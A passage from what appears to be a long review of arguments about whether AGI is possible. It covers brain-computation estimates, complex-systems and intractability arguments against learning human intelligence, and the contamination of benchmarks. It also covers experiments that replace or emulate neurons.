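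Byrnes's claim would be in doubt if researchers found an ability that disappeared whenever they replaced the chemistry with a simpler rule and returned only when they restored the chemistry in detail. To show that the extra computation was unavoidable, they would also have to rule out every rule that might produce the same ability with less computation.

### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods. The first estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to match its performance. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives 0.1 to 1 spikes per second on average, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes arrive at synapses every second. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations for each, with the higher figure leaving room for complicated synapses and learning. This gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Working out when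 neurons fire takes a number of operations in the same range, and a basic Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would take about 10¹⁷ per second.

He doubts that the other signals add much to this, because each is slower, less precisely targeted, rarer or less clearly relevant to performance than ordinary spikes and synapses. This is a reasonable guess, but he says it relies heavily on what neuroscientists tend to emphasise, and they tend to emphasise what their instruments can measure. The neuroscientist Eve Marder told him that slow and fast processes interact, so modellers can't always treat them separately. If a program had to update every synapse each millisecond instead of only when a spike arrived, even the simplest version would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ operations per second.

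A different method scales up from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do. Hans Moravec estimated that a computer needs a billion calculations per second to do what the retina does, which suggests about 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. Scaling up from recent artificial networks that predict the retina's spikes produces estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰. Carlsmith gives these figures less weight, partly because the retina may not be typical and partly because the networks may be much larger than necessary.

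Carlsmith also considers an upper limit based on the brain's energy use. Under Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If each operation in a program that matched the brain corresponded to at least one bit erased in the brain, the program would need at most that many operations per second. Carlsmith finds such arguments persuasive but not conclusive. His last method, which he discusses only briefly, compares the amount of communication within brains and within computers. AI Impacts used it to estimate about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second.

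Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ operations per second are more likely than not to be enough to match the brain's performance, and gives a probability of less than 10 percent that more than 10²¹ are necessary. He stresses that he isn't a neuroscientist and that neuroscientists have reached no consensus. He also assumes that a powerful enough computer could do every cognitive task a brain can, so his report is evidence about how much computation AGI would need, not about whether computation is sufficient for it.

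### The cost of a simulation and the cost of a task

An upper bound on the computing power a task needs is an amount that is certainly enough, and a lower bound is an amount below which no method could succeed. If someone can simulate a neuron accurately with a million operations per second, then that is an upper bound for doing the neuron's job, but another method may need far fewer. To show that AGI is impossible because it needs too much computing power, one would need a lower bound for human-level performance that no computer could ever meet.

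Even without the errors Byrnes found, Dettmers's claimed lower bound on computation would apply only to simulating the brain in a particular way. Suppose someone takes 30 seconds to multiply two numbers in her head. Simulating her brain for those 30 seconds, at 10²¹ operations per second, would take 3 × 10²² operations, but a pocket calculator gets the same answer with one multiplication.

For a more realistic test, Carlsmith applies his first method to the V100, an Nvidia chip with about 20 billion transistors that switch roughly a billion times per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might count one operation per transistor per clock tick, or 2 × 10¹⁹ per second. The chip actually performs about 10¹⁴, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. Carlsmith points out that the method could also give too low an estimate if it left out something essential.

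Dettmers thinks that evolution strongly optimised the brain, because neurons need so much energy that our ancestors could feed large brains only after they learned to cook. He calls it arrogant to assume that engineers will find better algorithms. If he is right, his figure is relevant to the minimum computation required. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also told Carlsmith that, for at least some tasks, the brain's methods are probably close to the most efficient possible.

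But evolution kept down the energy and materials that cells use, not the number of operations a digital computer needs to imitate them. Cells spend no energy on diffusion, while a program has to calculate it. A method that is efficient for cells may therefore be inefficient for a computer, and vice versa, as the multiplication example shows. Strong lower bounds on computation are extremely hard to prove even for simple, precisely defined problems, and nobody has proved one for human-level intelligence.

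### Dettmers's later arguments and current hardware

About five years after his post, Dettmers wrote on an internet forum, as tim_dettmers, that his opinion hadn't changed and that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". He argued that engineers can't build parts smaller than atoms, that a chip can get rid of only so much heat, and that the speed of light limits how many chips can usefully work together. He saw quantum computers as the only real possibility.

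He also defined AGI more strictly than this report does, requiring it to respond as sensibly as a competent person and make no "silly" mistakes. He wrote that if a system only had to solve problems better than humans on average, he would largely agree with a colleague's forecast of when AGI would arrive.

Dettmers returned to the subject in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (2025), where he says that discussions of AGI neglect "the physical reality of computation". According to a summary in the trade publication OODA Loop, he thinks AGI may never emerge because the idea doesn't account for the physical limits of computers.

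Hardware has physical limits, but AGI would no longer be far beyond them if it needed 10²¹ operations per second, as Dettmers estimated. He compared his estimate with a supercomputer that reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in practice, almost two million times fewer. Nvidia's H100 chip, released in 2022, has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision. In 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis had around 200,000 chips at least as fast as the H100, for a total peak of about 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Nvidia's next generation of chips is more than twice as fast, so fewer than half a million of them would reach 10²¹.

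Dettmers would object that these are peak speeds, and that chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. This is a fair criticism, and Carlsmith's estimates also assume that memory and communication aren't bottlenecks. But slower chips could still run the same computation if given more time. If a brain simulation needed 10²¹ operations per second to run in real time and a cluster could manage only 10¹⁸, the simulation would run a thousand times slower, and a day of thought would take almost three years.

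## Whether a model of human intelligence can be written down or learned

Even if everything a brain does is computable and computers are fast enough to do it, AGI might still be impossible because nobody could ever obtain the right program. People could try to write down a model of human intelligence themselves, or have a learning procedure extract one from examples of what people do. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that neither will ever work, because mathematics can't adequately model the kind of system a human being is. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to have proved that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, even if human thought is itself a computation.

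### The argument from complex systems

In their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company in Cologne, and Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, expand on an argument from their 2021 article. They distinguish "logic systems", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations, from complex systems. They class a nuclear reactor as a logic system when it operates normally and as a complex system if it gets out of control. Complex systems take in energy from outside and don't settle into equilibrium. Their parts affect one another differently in different contexts, and parts can appear, disappear or change their function. The quantities needed to describe such a system may also change over time.

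Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if someone has an adequate mathematical model of the system.
2. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social environment.
3. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. No computer will therefore reproduce human intelligence.

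A model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the job. In a review of the book, the philosopher Simon (2023) illustrates the third step with the weather. Models of complex systems are approximations that fail over longer periods, which is why nobody knows whether it will rain next Saturday.

Landgrebe and Smith are materialists who don't think that neurons have some uncomputable power. In their 2026 paper, they claim that nobody can obtain the equations for a complex system's dynamics, the numbers to put into them or the starting conditions. They do not claim that the dynamics would be uncomputable if someone knew them. This position is compatible with the replication argument, which only requires that a computable model of each neuron exists. But elsewhere in the paper they describe complex systems as "out of scope for mathematics", which sounds like a denial that any such model exists.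 The weaker claim, that nobody can obtain the model, is more plausible, and if true it would still prevent anyone from building an AGI.

### What non-ergodicity does to prediction

Landgrebe and Smith's mathematical argument centers on a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same averages as looking at many cases at once. Their example is a bottle of water at rest. Over a very long time, a single molecule is equally likely to be anywhere in the bottle, so its positions over that time are distributed like the positions of all the molecules at one moment.

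The exact definition starts with a rule T that moves a system from one state to the next without changing the probability of any set of states. The system is ergodic if every set of states that T never leads into or out of has probability 0 or 1. It therefore can't get trapped in one part of its range while another part, which also had a real chance of containing it, stays out of reach. In 1931 the American mathematician George Birkhoff proved that for almost every starting state x of such a system, and any measurable quantity f with a finite average:

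(1/n) · [f(x) + f(Tx) + … + f(Tⁿ⁻¹x)] → E[f] as n grows

The left side is the average over time, and E[f] is the average over all possible states. In a non-ergodic process, the two averages can differ.

Landgrebe and Smith borrow a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to show how. In each round, a coin toss multiplies a player's money by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5 percent per round. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss multiply their money by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9 ≈ 0.949 per round, a loss of about 5 percent.

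Suppose four players start with $100 each, and each gets a different one of the four possible sequences of results over two rounds. They end up with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners bring the expected average to about $13,000, while the typical player has about 50 cents left.

The gamble shows that an average over many people can badly mislead one person about their own future, but not that non-ergodic processes are impossible to model. A short program can simulate the game, and someone who watched a few dozen rounds could work out the rule. Some non-ergodic processes are even easier to model. Suppose a bag contains a two-headed coin and a two-tailed coin, and someone draws one and keeps tossing it. The share of heads will be either 0 or 1, although the average over many such draws is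 one half. The process is non-ergodic, yet you can predict every later toss from the first. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the gamble doesn't generalise to real complex systems, so something more than non-ergodicity must make those systems hard to model.

Their better point concerns machine learning. Training adjusts a program f to reduce its average error on n examples:

R̂(f) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

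Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ is the right output, and ℓ measures how wrong the program's answer is. With enough examples, a low average error implies that the program will also do well on new examples, provided they come from the same probability distribution. This guarantee fails if the world changes or the program meets kinds of situations that its training data didn't include. Landgrebe and Smith think it always fails for human intelligence, because people and their surroundings keep producing new situations.

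They are right that the guarantee no longer holds, but a program can succeed without one. Suppose two programs learn to add from the same examples, all with numbers below 1,000. One memorises the answers, while the other learns to carry digits. Neither makes errors in training, but only the second can then add numbers in the millions. The formula for average error can't be used to tell them apart beforehand, so showing that no program could cope with new situations requires showing that no program could learn the right method.

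### A description of every particle

One reply to Landgrebe and Smith is that a universal quantum computer could simulate the brain, because by Deutsch's principle it can simulate any physical system. Landgrebe and Smith answer that the principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation needs a description to start from. In quantum mechanics, one can calculate the later state of a closed system by applying e^(−iHt/ħ) to its current state, where H is the Hamiltonian, the mathematical expression for the system's energy. For a human brain, H would have to cover roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. The brain also isn't a closed system. It constantly exchanges energy and information with its environment, so one would have to include the environment too.

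Nobody will ever measure all this, but neuroscientists don't build their models from particles. Hodgkin and Huxley predicted the spikes of the squid's giant axon with four variables for each patch of membrane, without knowing the axon's quantum state. The missing details would matter only if intelligence depended on them, and random noise in the cells continually changes them. A model at the level of synapses and ion channels would need far less information. Neuroscientists may never collect even that much from a human brain, but this depends on their instruments, and Landgrebe and Smith's argument about particles doesn't show whether they can.

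Landgrebe and Smith also object that even an exact simulation of a brain would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment. But a living brain also goes through only one course of events and cannot reliably predict what will happen, and people are still intelligent.

### Coping without an adequate model

Simon (2024), in *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?*, reconstructs two arguments from the book. By "our brains are computers" he means that computations in the brain explain human-level intelligence. He calls the first reconstruction the Coping Argument:

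1. Some complex systems are impossible to model adequately on a computer.
2. People cope.
3. If our brains are computers, people cope only if they adequately model some of the complex systems around them.
4. Our brains are therefore not computers.

Simon grants the first premise for the sake of argument, although he points out that approximation often works well even for systems that may be chaotic. In 2022, for example, NASA changed the course of an asteroid 160 metres wide and about 7 million miles away by crashing a spacecraft into it. His main objection is that "cope" has two meanings. If it means doing as well as someone with adequate models of the weather, the economy and other people, then people don't cope. Nobody knows whether it will be raining on their street at 3 p.m. a month from now, so they pack both sun cream and an umbrella, and most investors fail to beat the stock market.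 If "cope" only means getting by as well as people do, the second premise is true, but there is no longer any reason to believe the third, because people rely heavily on rules of thumb and a computer can follow those too.

In the second reconstruction, the Emulation Argument, the brain isn't a computer because it is itself one of the systems that can't be modeled adequately, so no computer can emulate it faithfully enough. Simon replies by distinguishing types from tokens. It may be impossible to build a copy of him that would always make the same choices, but human-level intelligence only requires a system of the right type. Similarly, someone who doesn't know an artificial neural network's exact connection strengths can't build a copy that will always make the same decisions, yet the network is plainly computational.

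He compares the demand for a perfect copy to complaining that the SP-1200, a 1980s drum machine, couldn't reproduce all the tiny variations in a human drummer's timing. Musicians still made real music with it. To show that a machine isn't intelligent, a critic would need to find a difference from humans that makes it unintelligent, not just any difference.

Rapaport thinks that Landgrebe and Smith's book confuses the claim that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems with the claim that no method of modelling them is logically possible. The book provides evidence for the first claim but asserts the second without a proof of impossibility like the one for the halting problem. Landgrebe and Smith accept that mathematicians will discover new types of model. But they say that AGI would require a greater advance than the invention of calculus, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg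 as authorities who ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors couldn't have imagined calculus either.

Engineers also build things they can't fully model. The book counts steam engines and computers among the systems that mathematics can't completely analyse, and Rapaport observes that people build them anyway. He applies the same reasoning to the book's requirement that self-driving cars be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers don't meet this standard, and a car with fewer serious accidents would be good enough.

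Responding to both critics, Landgrebe and Smith deny making the Coping Argument, which they agree is flawed, and deny assuming that an AGI would have to be a perfect emulation. Their stated objection is that nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence a foraging parrot shows when it masters an unfamiliar situation without trial and error. This is a fair description of current knowledge, but Rapaport asked why that knowledge could never improve.

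### Whether people could learn either

The argument from shifting distributions can be tested on people, since they also learn from a limited past and then face situations that differ from it. People who grew up before smartphones had no examples of them to learn from as children, yet many later learned to use one. The lack of a statistical guarantee therefore doesn't make success impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that intelligence is the ability to respond appropriately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and that the human brain can do this. They argue that the comparison with people fails because machines only fit curves to past data.

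However, no brain is completely unprepared. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and each person adds years of experience. Both kinds of preparation come from the past, and neither guarantees success in a changed world. In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume argued similarly that no logical proof can show that the future will resemble the past. People manage anyway because enough of the world stays the same. For example, the pictures, words and buttons on smartphones were familiar from elsewhere.

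For the argument to apply only to machines, the brain would have to handle new situations in a way that no program could. Landgrebe and Smith say the brain can do this because it is itself a complex system. That may be part of the explanation, but they don't describe a step that a program couldn't carry out. Simon notes that a hurricane is also complex, and its complexity doesn't make it good at surviving.

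They also argue that people depend on practical intelligence, which works unconsciously, and that nobody could ever collect data to train a machine in it. A skilled carpenter, for example, can't describe everything her hands do. But engineers can record her movements and the forces she applies without asking her to describe them, and a robot can generate its own data by practising. The objection also matters less if AGI only has to do intellectual tasks.

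### Uses that nobody can list in advance

In 2022 the biologists Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman made a related argument about affordances, the possibilities for action that an object offers to a particular organism. A screwdriver can turn screws, but it can also open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scratch a message into wood. Roli and his colleagues argue that nobody can list all such uses in advance or deduce new ones from old ones. They say an algorithm works within a set of possibilities that its programmer has fixed, so it can't discover new affordances as organisms do.

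A screwdriver may well have unlimited uses, but a program can deal with an unlimited set without storing a list of its members. A calculator with enough memory can add any two whole numbers, although nobody could list all the pairs. Similarly, if a person can describe a new use for a screwdriver, they can do so in a finite string of letters, and a program can produce any finite string. The difficult part is recognising which strings describe uses that would work. People do this by drawing on what they know about screwdrivers, doors and paint, or by trying things out. Roli and his colleagues would need to show that no program could do the same, and they can't show this just by pointing out that the uses are unlimited.

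### What a network can represent

Even if nobody can write down a model of human intelligence, a learning procedure might find one. Optimists often cite the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko proved in 1989, as did Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White. It states that a neural network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range as closely as one likes, if the layer has enough units.

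In a network with one input, each hidden unit can produce an S-shaped step at a chosen place. Subtracting a second step a little further along leaves a bump. By adding up many narrow bumps of different heights, the network can approximate any continuous curve, and narrower bumps give a closer fit.

Landgrebe and Smith accept the theorem but point out three limits. It doesn't show that training will find the right connection strengths, it covers only a bounded range of inputs, and it assumes that there is a stable function to approximate. The first limit matters because a network that could represent human intelligence is useless if no one can find it.

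Their third limit is less of a problem than it appears. A person may answer the same question differently on Tuesday because of what happened on Monday, but one stable function can still describe this behavior if its input includes Monday's events as well as the question. That makes the input enormous, though, and learning such a function from examples can be extremely hard.

### The Ingenia theorem

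van Rooij and colleagues try to prove that this difficulty is insurmountable in practice. They accept the assumption that human cognition is a form of computation, and imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Ingenia can sample as many pairs of a situation and a human response as time allows, the data contain no errors, and any learning method is available, including methods that nobody has invented yet.

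The task is to find a program A, no longer than K symbols, that does slightly better than guessing. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the set of behaviours that a human might show in situation s. The program has to satisfy:

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, as long as it doesn't shrink faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d. If situations are 1,000 binary digits long and d is 1, for example, beating chance by a tenth of a percentage point is enough. The learning method also doesn't have to succeed every time.

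The proof compares this task with a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives samples that each consist of a binary string x and a single digit y. Either some short, fast program always predicts y from x, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver has to find out which. This can be hard because a short program can scramble its input the way a cipher does, so that the samples look random to anyone who doesn't have the program. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that the problem is intractable under standard assumptions in computer science.

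Suppose that a fast learning method M could do Ingenia's task. One could then solve Perfect-vs-Chance as follows:

1. Give M the samples, treating each x as a situation and each y as the behaviour.
2. Test the program that M produces on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the program with the best score.
4. If its score is clearly better than chance, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that none does.

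If a perfect program exists, at least one of the attempts with M will probably produce a program that beats chance. If none exists, no short program can beat chance. Every step is fast, so the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly. This is impossible by Hirahara's result, so a fast method like M can't exist.

van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any system that engineers build in the next few decades is astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind. They call existing systems "decoys", and maintain that these systems must behave unlike humans in exponentially many situations, even if they look convincing in loose tests.

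### The trouble with unrestricted data

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof addresses a different task from the one van Rooij and her colleagues describe. Ingenia's task uses samples of human behaviour, but the proof requires M to work on samples from any source that a reasonably fast program could generate, including ciphers. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every such source, which is unsurprising because computer scientists have known since the 1980s that some efficiently computable functions are unlearnable. It doesn't show that human behaviour is one of the unlearnable cases.

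If one replaces "human behaviour" with "labels for photographs", the mathematics stays the same, and the proof would show that no computer can feasibly learn to sort the pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A neural network did this in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the same proof would show that no machine can learn to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, an even simpler task that takes a few lines of code.

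Intractable problems often have easy special cases. Deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once is intractable in general, as far as anyone knows, but it is easy if each condition involves only two statements. Human behaviour also has a lot of structure that a learner could exploit. For example, chess players make legal moves, and speakers mostly follow the grammar of their language. To repair the proof, van Rooij and her colleagues would need to define human behaviour mathematically and prove that behaviour of that kind is hard to learn from.

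They might reply that people can follow any algorithm with pencil and paper, so human behaviour includes the output of ciphers. Guerzhoy considers a version of this reply. If the data include the person's written working, the behaviour becomes easier to learn to predict. If the data leave it out, the task may be hard for an uninteresting reason. No human or machine can learn to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key, so an AGI doesn't need that ability.

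The proof also leaves open what a learner can do with a good inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Every practical learning method has such a bias. Convolutional networks learn to recognise images well partly because they treat a shape the same way wherever it appears. No bias helps with every possible source of data, but a good one can make it feasible to learn from a particular source. Children presumably inherit biases that suit human language and social life. Engineers might never find a bias that works as well, but Guerzhoy says that nobody has proved they can't. He also says that he hasn't proved AGI possible.

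*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) sorts the arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. Many are claims about learning, even if they sound like claims about what computers can do at all. For example, the computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that language models lack a model of the world. A large enough network could represent one, so the question is whether it could learn one from text.

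Guerzhoy also argues that if producing a human-level speaker is intractable for any physical process, evolution must have solved an intractable problem. Either the problem isn't really intractable, he argues, or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. This is a good reason for a materialist to doubt the strongest claims of intractability, but the problem could also be intractable in general and still solvable at human scale. Intractability describes how the time and resources a problem requires grow as its cases get larger without limit, and evolution had to produce only one species. That one case may have required a great deal of both, but no more than Earth could supply over billions of years. The same distinction weakens van Rooij and her colleagues' conclusion, because engineers also need to succeed only at human scale.

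### Test scores as evidence

If theory can't settle whether a program can learn general intelligence, one can look at what existing programs do. Many people take rising scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, as a sign that AGI is approaching. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the scores are unreliable. Language models learn from vast amounts of internet text, which often includes the test questions and their answers. This overlap, called contamination, lets a model score well by reproducing memorized answers.

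Their main example is SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 problems from real software projects. The best reported scores were near 80 percent on SWE-bench Verified, a smaller set that people had checked. In February 2026 OpenAI announced it would stop reporting results on this smaller set. Its staff had examined 138 problems that a strong model often failed to solve, and found that 59.4 percent had serious flaws, including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that leading models from several companies could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory.

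Contamination makes a model look more capable than it is, while tests that reject correct solutions make it look less capable. About 82 of the 500 problems are flawed. If all of them rejected correct answers, a perfect programmer would score only about 84 percent. The audit therefore shows that the scores are hard to interpret, but it doesn't show that the models can't program.

SWE-bench Pro, released in 2025, was meant to reduce contamination. Landgrebe and Smith report that leading models scored about 23 percent on it at release, compared with over 70 percent for similar models on the older set. They acknowledge that its problems are also longer and harder, which explains part of the gap. But in February 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 56.8 percent on the public part of the benchmark, although public problems can end up in models' training data over time.

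Similar doubts apply to other kinds of test. Researchers hid one of the wrong options in multiple-choice questions and found that some commercial models could guess the missing text, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects such contamination in all circumstances. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers, some companies privately tested many versions of a model and published only the best result. Landgrebe and Smith see all this as a case of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

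They don't claim that these failures prove their thesis that no machine will ever be an AGI, and they accept that a faulty test can't establish it. They also accept that models continue to improve on tests that resist contamination, though more modestly, and that language models are very useful to programmers who carefully check the output.

But Landgrebe and Smith do predict that if examiners keep renewing their tests with material that models have never seen, the results will show that machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that are absent from their training data. Taken literally, this is already false, because almost any long sentence that a user types is new, and models routinely translate or summarise such sentences. The prediction is more interesting if it concerns problems that require new reasoning.

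The International Mathematical Olympiad is a reasonable test of that kind, because a committee chooses new problems for it every year. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. The olympiad's graders marked Google DeepMind's solutions, while OpenAI had former medallists mark its solutions. Neither system could have memorised the answers, but olympiad problems resemble those of earlier years in style, have definite answers, and don't change while a contestant is working on them. The results are good evidence against the claim that machines only repeat their training data, but weaker evidence about the open-ended situations that Landgrebe and Smith have in mind.

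Some researchers think the question is already settled. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, who had both worked at Google for years, argued that language models were already AGI because they could handle a very wide range of topics and tasks. Landgrebe and Smith replied that ChatGPT is narrow AI because it can respond only to prompts about what its training data contain. Rapaport, who thinks AGI may be possible, denied that such models understand language. He wrote that they lacked a real ability to remember, plan and revise their beliefs, but that nobody has shown any of these abilities to be uncomputable. Guerzhoy expects that if a machine ever reaches human-level language ability, people will see it demonstrated before anyone proves it is possible.

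## Experiments that replace neurons or emulate nervous systems

The replication argument requires a computable model that matches each neuron closely enough (premise 3) and a computer that can run all the models together (premise 4). Neuroscientists have tested parts of both premises by wiring artificial neurons into living circuits, fitting models to individual cells, and simulating systems as small as a worm's nervous system and as large as a mouse's cortex.

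### Artificial neurons in living circuits

Moravec imagined a surgeon replacing a brain one neuron at a time. Experimenters have done something similar with crabs and lobsters. These animals have a small cluster of neurons near the stomach, the stomatogastric ganglion, which keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. *Functional connectivity in a rhythmic inhibitory circuit using Granger causality* reports 26 neurons in the crab's ganglion. About a third of them produce the pyloric rhythm, which moves the muscles at the exit of the stomach. Three electrically connected cells fire a burst together and inhibit the others. When the burst ends, the other cells rebound from the inhibition and fire in a fixed order, and the cycle repeats.

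In 2000 Attila Szücs and colleagues built an analog electronic neuron for the lobster's version of this circuit and tuned it to produce the same patterns of bursts as the lobster's cells. An adjustable artificial synapse passed current in both directions between the device and living pyloric neurons. The researchers had isolated these neurons from their usual partners, which disrupted the normal rhythm. Connecting the electronic neuron restored the rhythm, even if the device had been firing irregularly by itself, as isolated pyloric neurons often do. Changing the strength or sign of the connection changed the rhythm.

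Szücs and colleagues checked whether the normal pattern of bursts returned, not whether individual spikes matched. This standard suits a circuit that has to move muscles in the right order. The experiment shows that living neurons can work normally with a device that contains no proteins or cell chemistry, at least for one simple rhythm. But because the device was analog, the experiment doesn't directly show that a program could have done the same.

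The dynamic clamp, a technique that neuroscientists introduced in the early 1990s, does use a digital computer. Electrodes measure the voltages of living neurons, a program calculates the current that some missing synapse or ion channel would have produced, and the electrodes inject that current. The program repeats this thousands of times per second. For an artificial synapse from cell 1 to cell 2, the current is:

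I = g · s(V₁) · (E − V₂)

Here g is the synapse's maximum conductance, s(V₁) is the fraction of it that cell 1's voltage turns on, and E is the voltage at which the current stops. Suppose g is 100 nanosiemens, half of it is on, E is −80 mV and cell 2 is at −50 mV. The program then injects 100 × 0.5 × (−80 + 50) = −1,500 picoamps, which pushes cell 2 away from its threshold.

*Reciprocally inhibitory circuits operating with distinct mechanisms are differently robust to perturbation* describes a circuit made of two living neurons and a computer. The experimenters used drugs to isolate the two neurons in a crab's ganglion, then used the computer to make each neuron inhibit the other. The computer also gave each cell an extra inward current that builds up while the cell's voltage is low. The pair can then fire in alternation. The firing cell silences the other until the extra current in the silent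 cell overcomes the inhibition, and the two swap roles.

This is direct evidence for premise 3 in the case of particular synapses and ion channels, because calculated currents functioned in place of natural ones. The living cells still produced everything else, including the spikes.

A digital chip can also run every neuron in a small circuit. *Real-time biomimetic Central Pattern Generators in an FPGA for hybrid experiments* compares eight digital neurons with the living circuit they imitate, which paces the heartbeat of a leech:

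| Feature | Living circuit | Digital circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one cycle | 10–12 s | 11.2 s |
| Share of the cycle spent firing | 57% | 46% |
| Average spikes per second in a burst | 11.9 | 11.2 |
| Spikes per second at the start of a burst | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| Spikes per second at the peak | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Spikes per second at the end | 5.8 | 9.3 |

The digital bursts have about the right cycle length and average firing rate, but they are too short and too even. We can't tell by comparing firing rates whether a leech's heart would beat normally with these bursts.

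### Fitting a chip to a rat's neurons

Szücs's device imitated a type of neuron, whereas Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues tried to copy particular cells in *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019). They designed an analog chip whose transistors imitate ion channels and worked out the equations that describe it. They then recorded from two kinds of rat neuron, a pyramidal cell in the hippocampus and a brainstem cell that helps control breathing. They injected a complicated current into each cell, and a program searched for settings that made the equations match the cell's voltage for about one second. With those settings fixed, they used the equations to predict the cells' responses to a total of 60 other currents.

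The predicted and measured voltages matched by 94 to 97 percent. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the score is 100 percent minus the typical error as a share of the voltage's full range, and a neuron spends most of its time between spikes. Suppose a cell fires ten spikes per second, each lasting 2 milliseconds, and a model is perfect except that it never spikes. If the error during a spike is half the full range, the typical error over the whole second is √(0.02 × 0.5²), or about 7 percent of the range, so the model would score about 93 percent.

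A stricter measure is the spike coincidence factor, which counts how many spikes the model and the cell produce at nearly the same time and corrects for matches expected by chance. A score of 0 is no better than chance, and 100 percent is a perfect match. In the examples Abu-Hassan and colleagues describe, the factor was 29 and 43 percent for the hippocampal cell and 56 and 71 percent for the breathing cell. When they fitted the same kind of equations to a Hodgkin–Huxley model instead of a living neuron, the factor was 91 and 97 percent.

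Some of the shortfall is unavoidable, because a living neuron's responses vary. The 43 percent figure is hard to judge because it doesn't allow for this variation, as the scoring in the spike-prediction competitions did. The model also treats the neuron as a single compartment. Abu-Hassan and colleagues injected current only into the cell body, and they say a model of a neuron receiving signals through its dendrites would need at least one more compartment.

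Abu-Hassan and colleagues made these predictions by solving the chip's equations on an ordinary computer, and checked separately that the chip's behaviour matched the equations. The experiment is therefore evidence about what a program can do, even though the chip is analog. It gives moderate support to premise 3 for the electrical behaviour of a cell body. It doesn't test replacement, because the chip never took a neuron's place in a living circuit. The researchers hope to use such chips in medical implants. Each artificial breathing neuron runs on 139 billionths of a watt, by their estimate a billionth of what an equivalent digital version would need.

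### A prosthesis for memory

Theodore Berger, Sam Deadwyler and colleagues built a device that intervenes in memory, which is closer to human intelligence than moving food or pacing a heart. People with severe damage to the hippocampus can't form new lasting memories of events. Within the hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. The researchers recorded spikes in both regions while rats remembered which of two levers they had just pressed, then fitted a mathematical model that predicts the spikes in CA1 from those in CA3. In 2011 they reported that a drug that disrupted the hippocampus made the rats forget more often, and that electrically stimulating CA1 in the patterns the model predicted improved their performance.

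In 2018 Robert Hampson and colleagues tried the method on epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The patients saw an image and had to pick it out from several others after a delay. When the researchers stimulated CA1 with patterns from a model fitted to each patient, scores rose by 37 percent over the patients' baseline. Recognition of images after a longer delay rose by 35 percent. A simpler version, published in 2024, used one fixed pattern for each category of image in 14 patients. Memory changed significantly in only about a fifth of the combinations of patient and category. Most of those changes were improvements, but some patients did worse.

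The device adds electrical pulses to the hippocampus rather than replacing it, and the living tissue still stores and retrieves the memory. Each electrode affects many cells at once, so the CA1 neurons may not have fired in the pattern the model predicted. The results show that signals from a computer can help a person remember, but they only weakly support premise 3, because nobody has shown that the model could replace a missing CA1.

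### Why nobody has emulated a worm

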